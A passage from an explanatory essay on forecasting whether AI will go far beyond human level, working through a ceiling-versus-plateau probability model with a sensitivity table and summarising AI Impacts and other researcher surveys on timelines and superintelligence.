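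Some work also gains little from extra workers. A group can search a million documents or test a million drug candidates in parallel, but a thousand copies of a system may be no faster than one at a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last. Genewein and colleagues think the main question is how many kinds of problem a group can divide up. If most research and development can be divided, groups of human-level systems could be superhuman in most of the ways that matter for a forecast. If only a narrow set of tasks can be divided, a plateau in single systems would limit progress on most other tasks.

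### Combining the parts into a forecast

A forecaster has to keep the ceiling and the plateau apart, because the evidence for each is different. Take a 3% chance that there is a near-human ceiling, and a 30% chance that, if there isn't, AI will stall for ten years after reaching the human level. The chance that it goes well beyond that level within the ten years is then

0.97 × 0.70 ≈ 68%.

Both inputs are illustrative. The next table shows what happens when they change.

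| Chance of a near-human ceiling | Chance of a ten-year plateau if there is no ceiling | Chance of going well beyond the human level |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30% | 68% |
| 0% | 30% | 70% |
| 10% | 30% | 63% |
| 3% | 10% | 87% |
| 3% | 60% | 39% |

Ruling out the ceiling adds only two percentage points to the answer, while varying the plateau across its plausible range changes it by almost fifty. Someone who already thinks a near-human ceiling is unlikely should therefore spend most of their effort investigating the plateau.

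"Plateau" has to cover everything that could hold AI back for ten years, including progress too slow to matter, a shortage of money, and a deliberate halt by governments after an accident. These causes overlap, so their probabilities shouldn't be combined as if they were independent. Better automatic checks, for example, would reduce the dependence on both human text and human graders, and if such checks proved impossible, both problems would remain. Five causes with a 7% chance each would give a total of about 30% (1 − 0.93^5) if they were independent, but only 7% if they overlapped completely.

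The 68% covers only single systems. If there is also a 40% chance that groups of copies would go well beyond the human level during a plateau, the total rises to 0.97 × (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.40), or about 80%. The 40% should be lower if the most likely cause of a plateau is a lack of money or computing power, because that would also limit the number of copies.

All these figures are also conditional on AI reaching the human level. Forecasting from today means multiplying them by the chance that it does so by the date in question. If that chance is 80%, the original 68% becomes 54%.

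The same inputs give the probability of a near-human ceiling if a ten-year stall does happen. A ceiling would certainly cause a stall, and the chance of a stall without one is 30%, so the total chance of a stall is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.30, or 32%. A stall would therefore raise the probability of a ceiling from 3% to 0.03/0.32, or about 9%. A problem with the method would still be about ten times as likely to be the explanation.

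### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers about what would follow "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would exist within thirty years after that point.

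This figure is only an indirect measure of whether researchers think intelligence can go far above the human level. The question counted machines as vastly better if they were either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so a researcher who believed in a near-human ceiling could still have given a high probability. A researcher who gave a low probability might have expected a plateau, or might have doubted that machines would be vastly better at *every* profession. The question also started from machines that already do every task better than human workers, which is beyond most definitions of the human level.

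Researchers in the survey also estimated the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. The median estimate was 20% within two years of high-level machine intelligence and 80% within thirty. Researchers seemed more confident of much faster progress than of vastly better machines, which makes sense if many machines could speed up research without each being far more intelligent than a person.

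Researchers gave these answers before the release of ChatGPT, and their views on timing have since changed a great deal. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports on the newest round of the survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The 1,580 respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, compared with 2059 in the 2022 round. For the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. The two questions are similar, so the 56-year gap between the answers is a reason not to rely heavily on any single number from the survey. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

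A smaller poll asked more directly about current methods. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 69.6% said superintelligence would require a technological breakthrough. More than half said the same about AGI, so many of them expect today's methods to fall short of even the human level.
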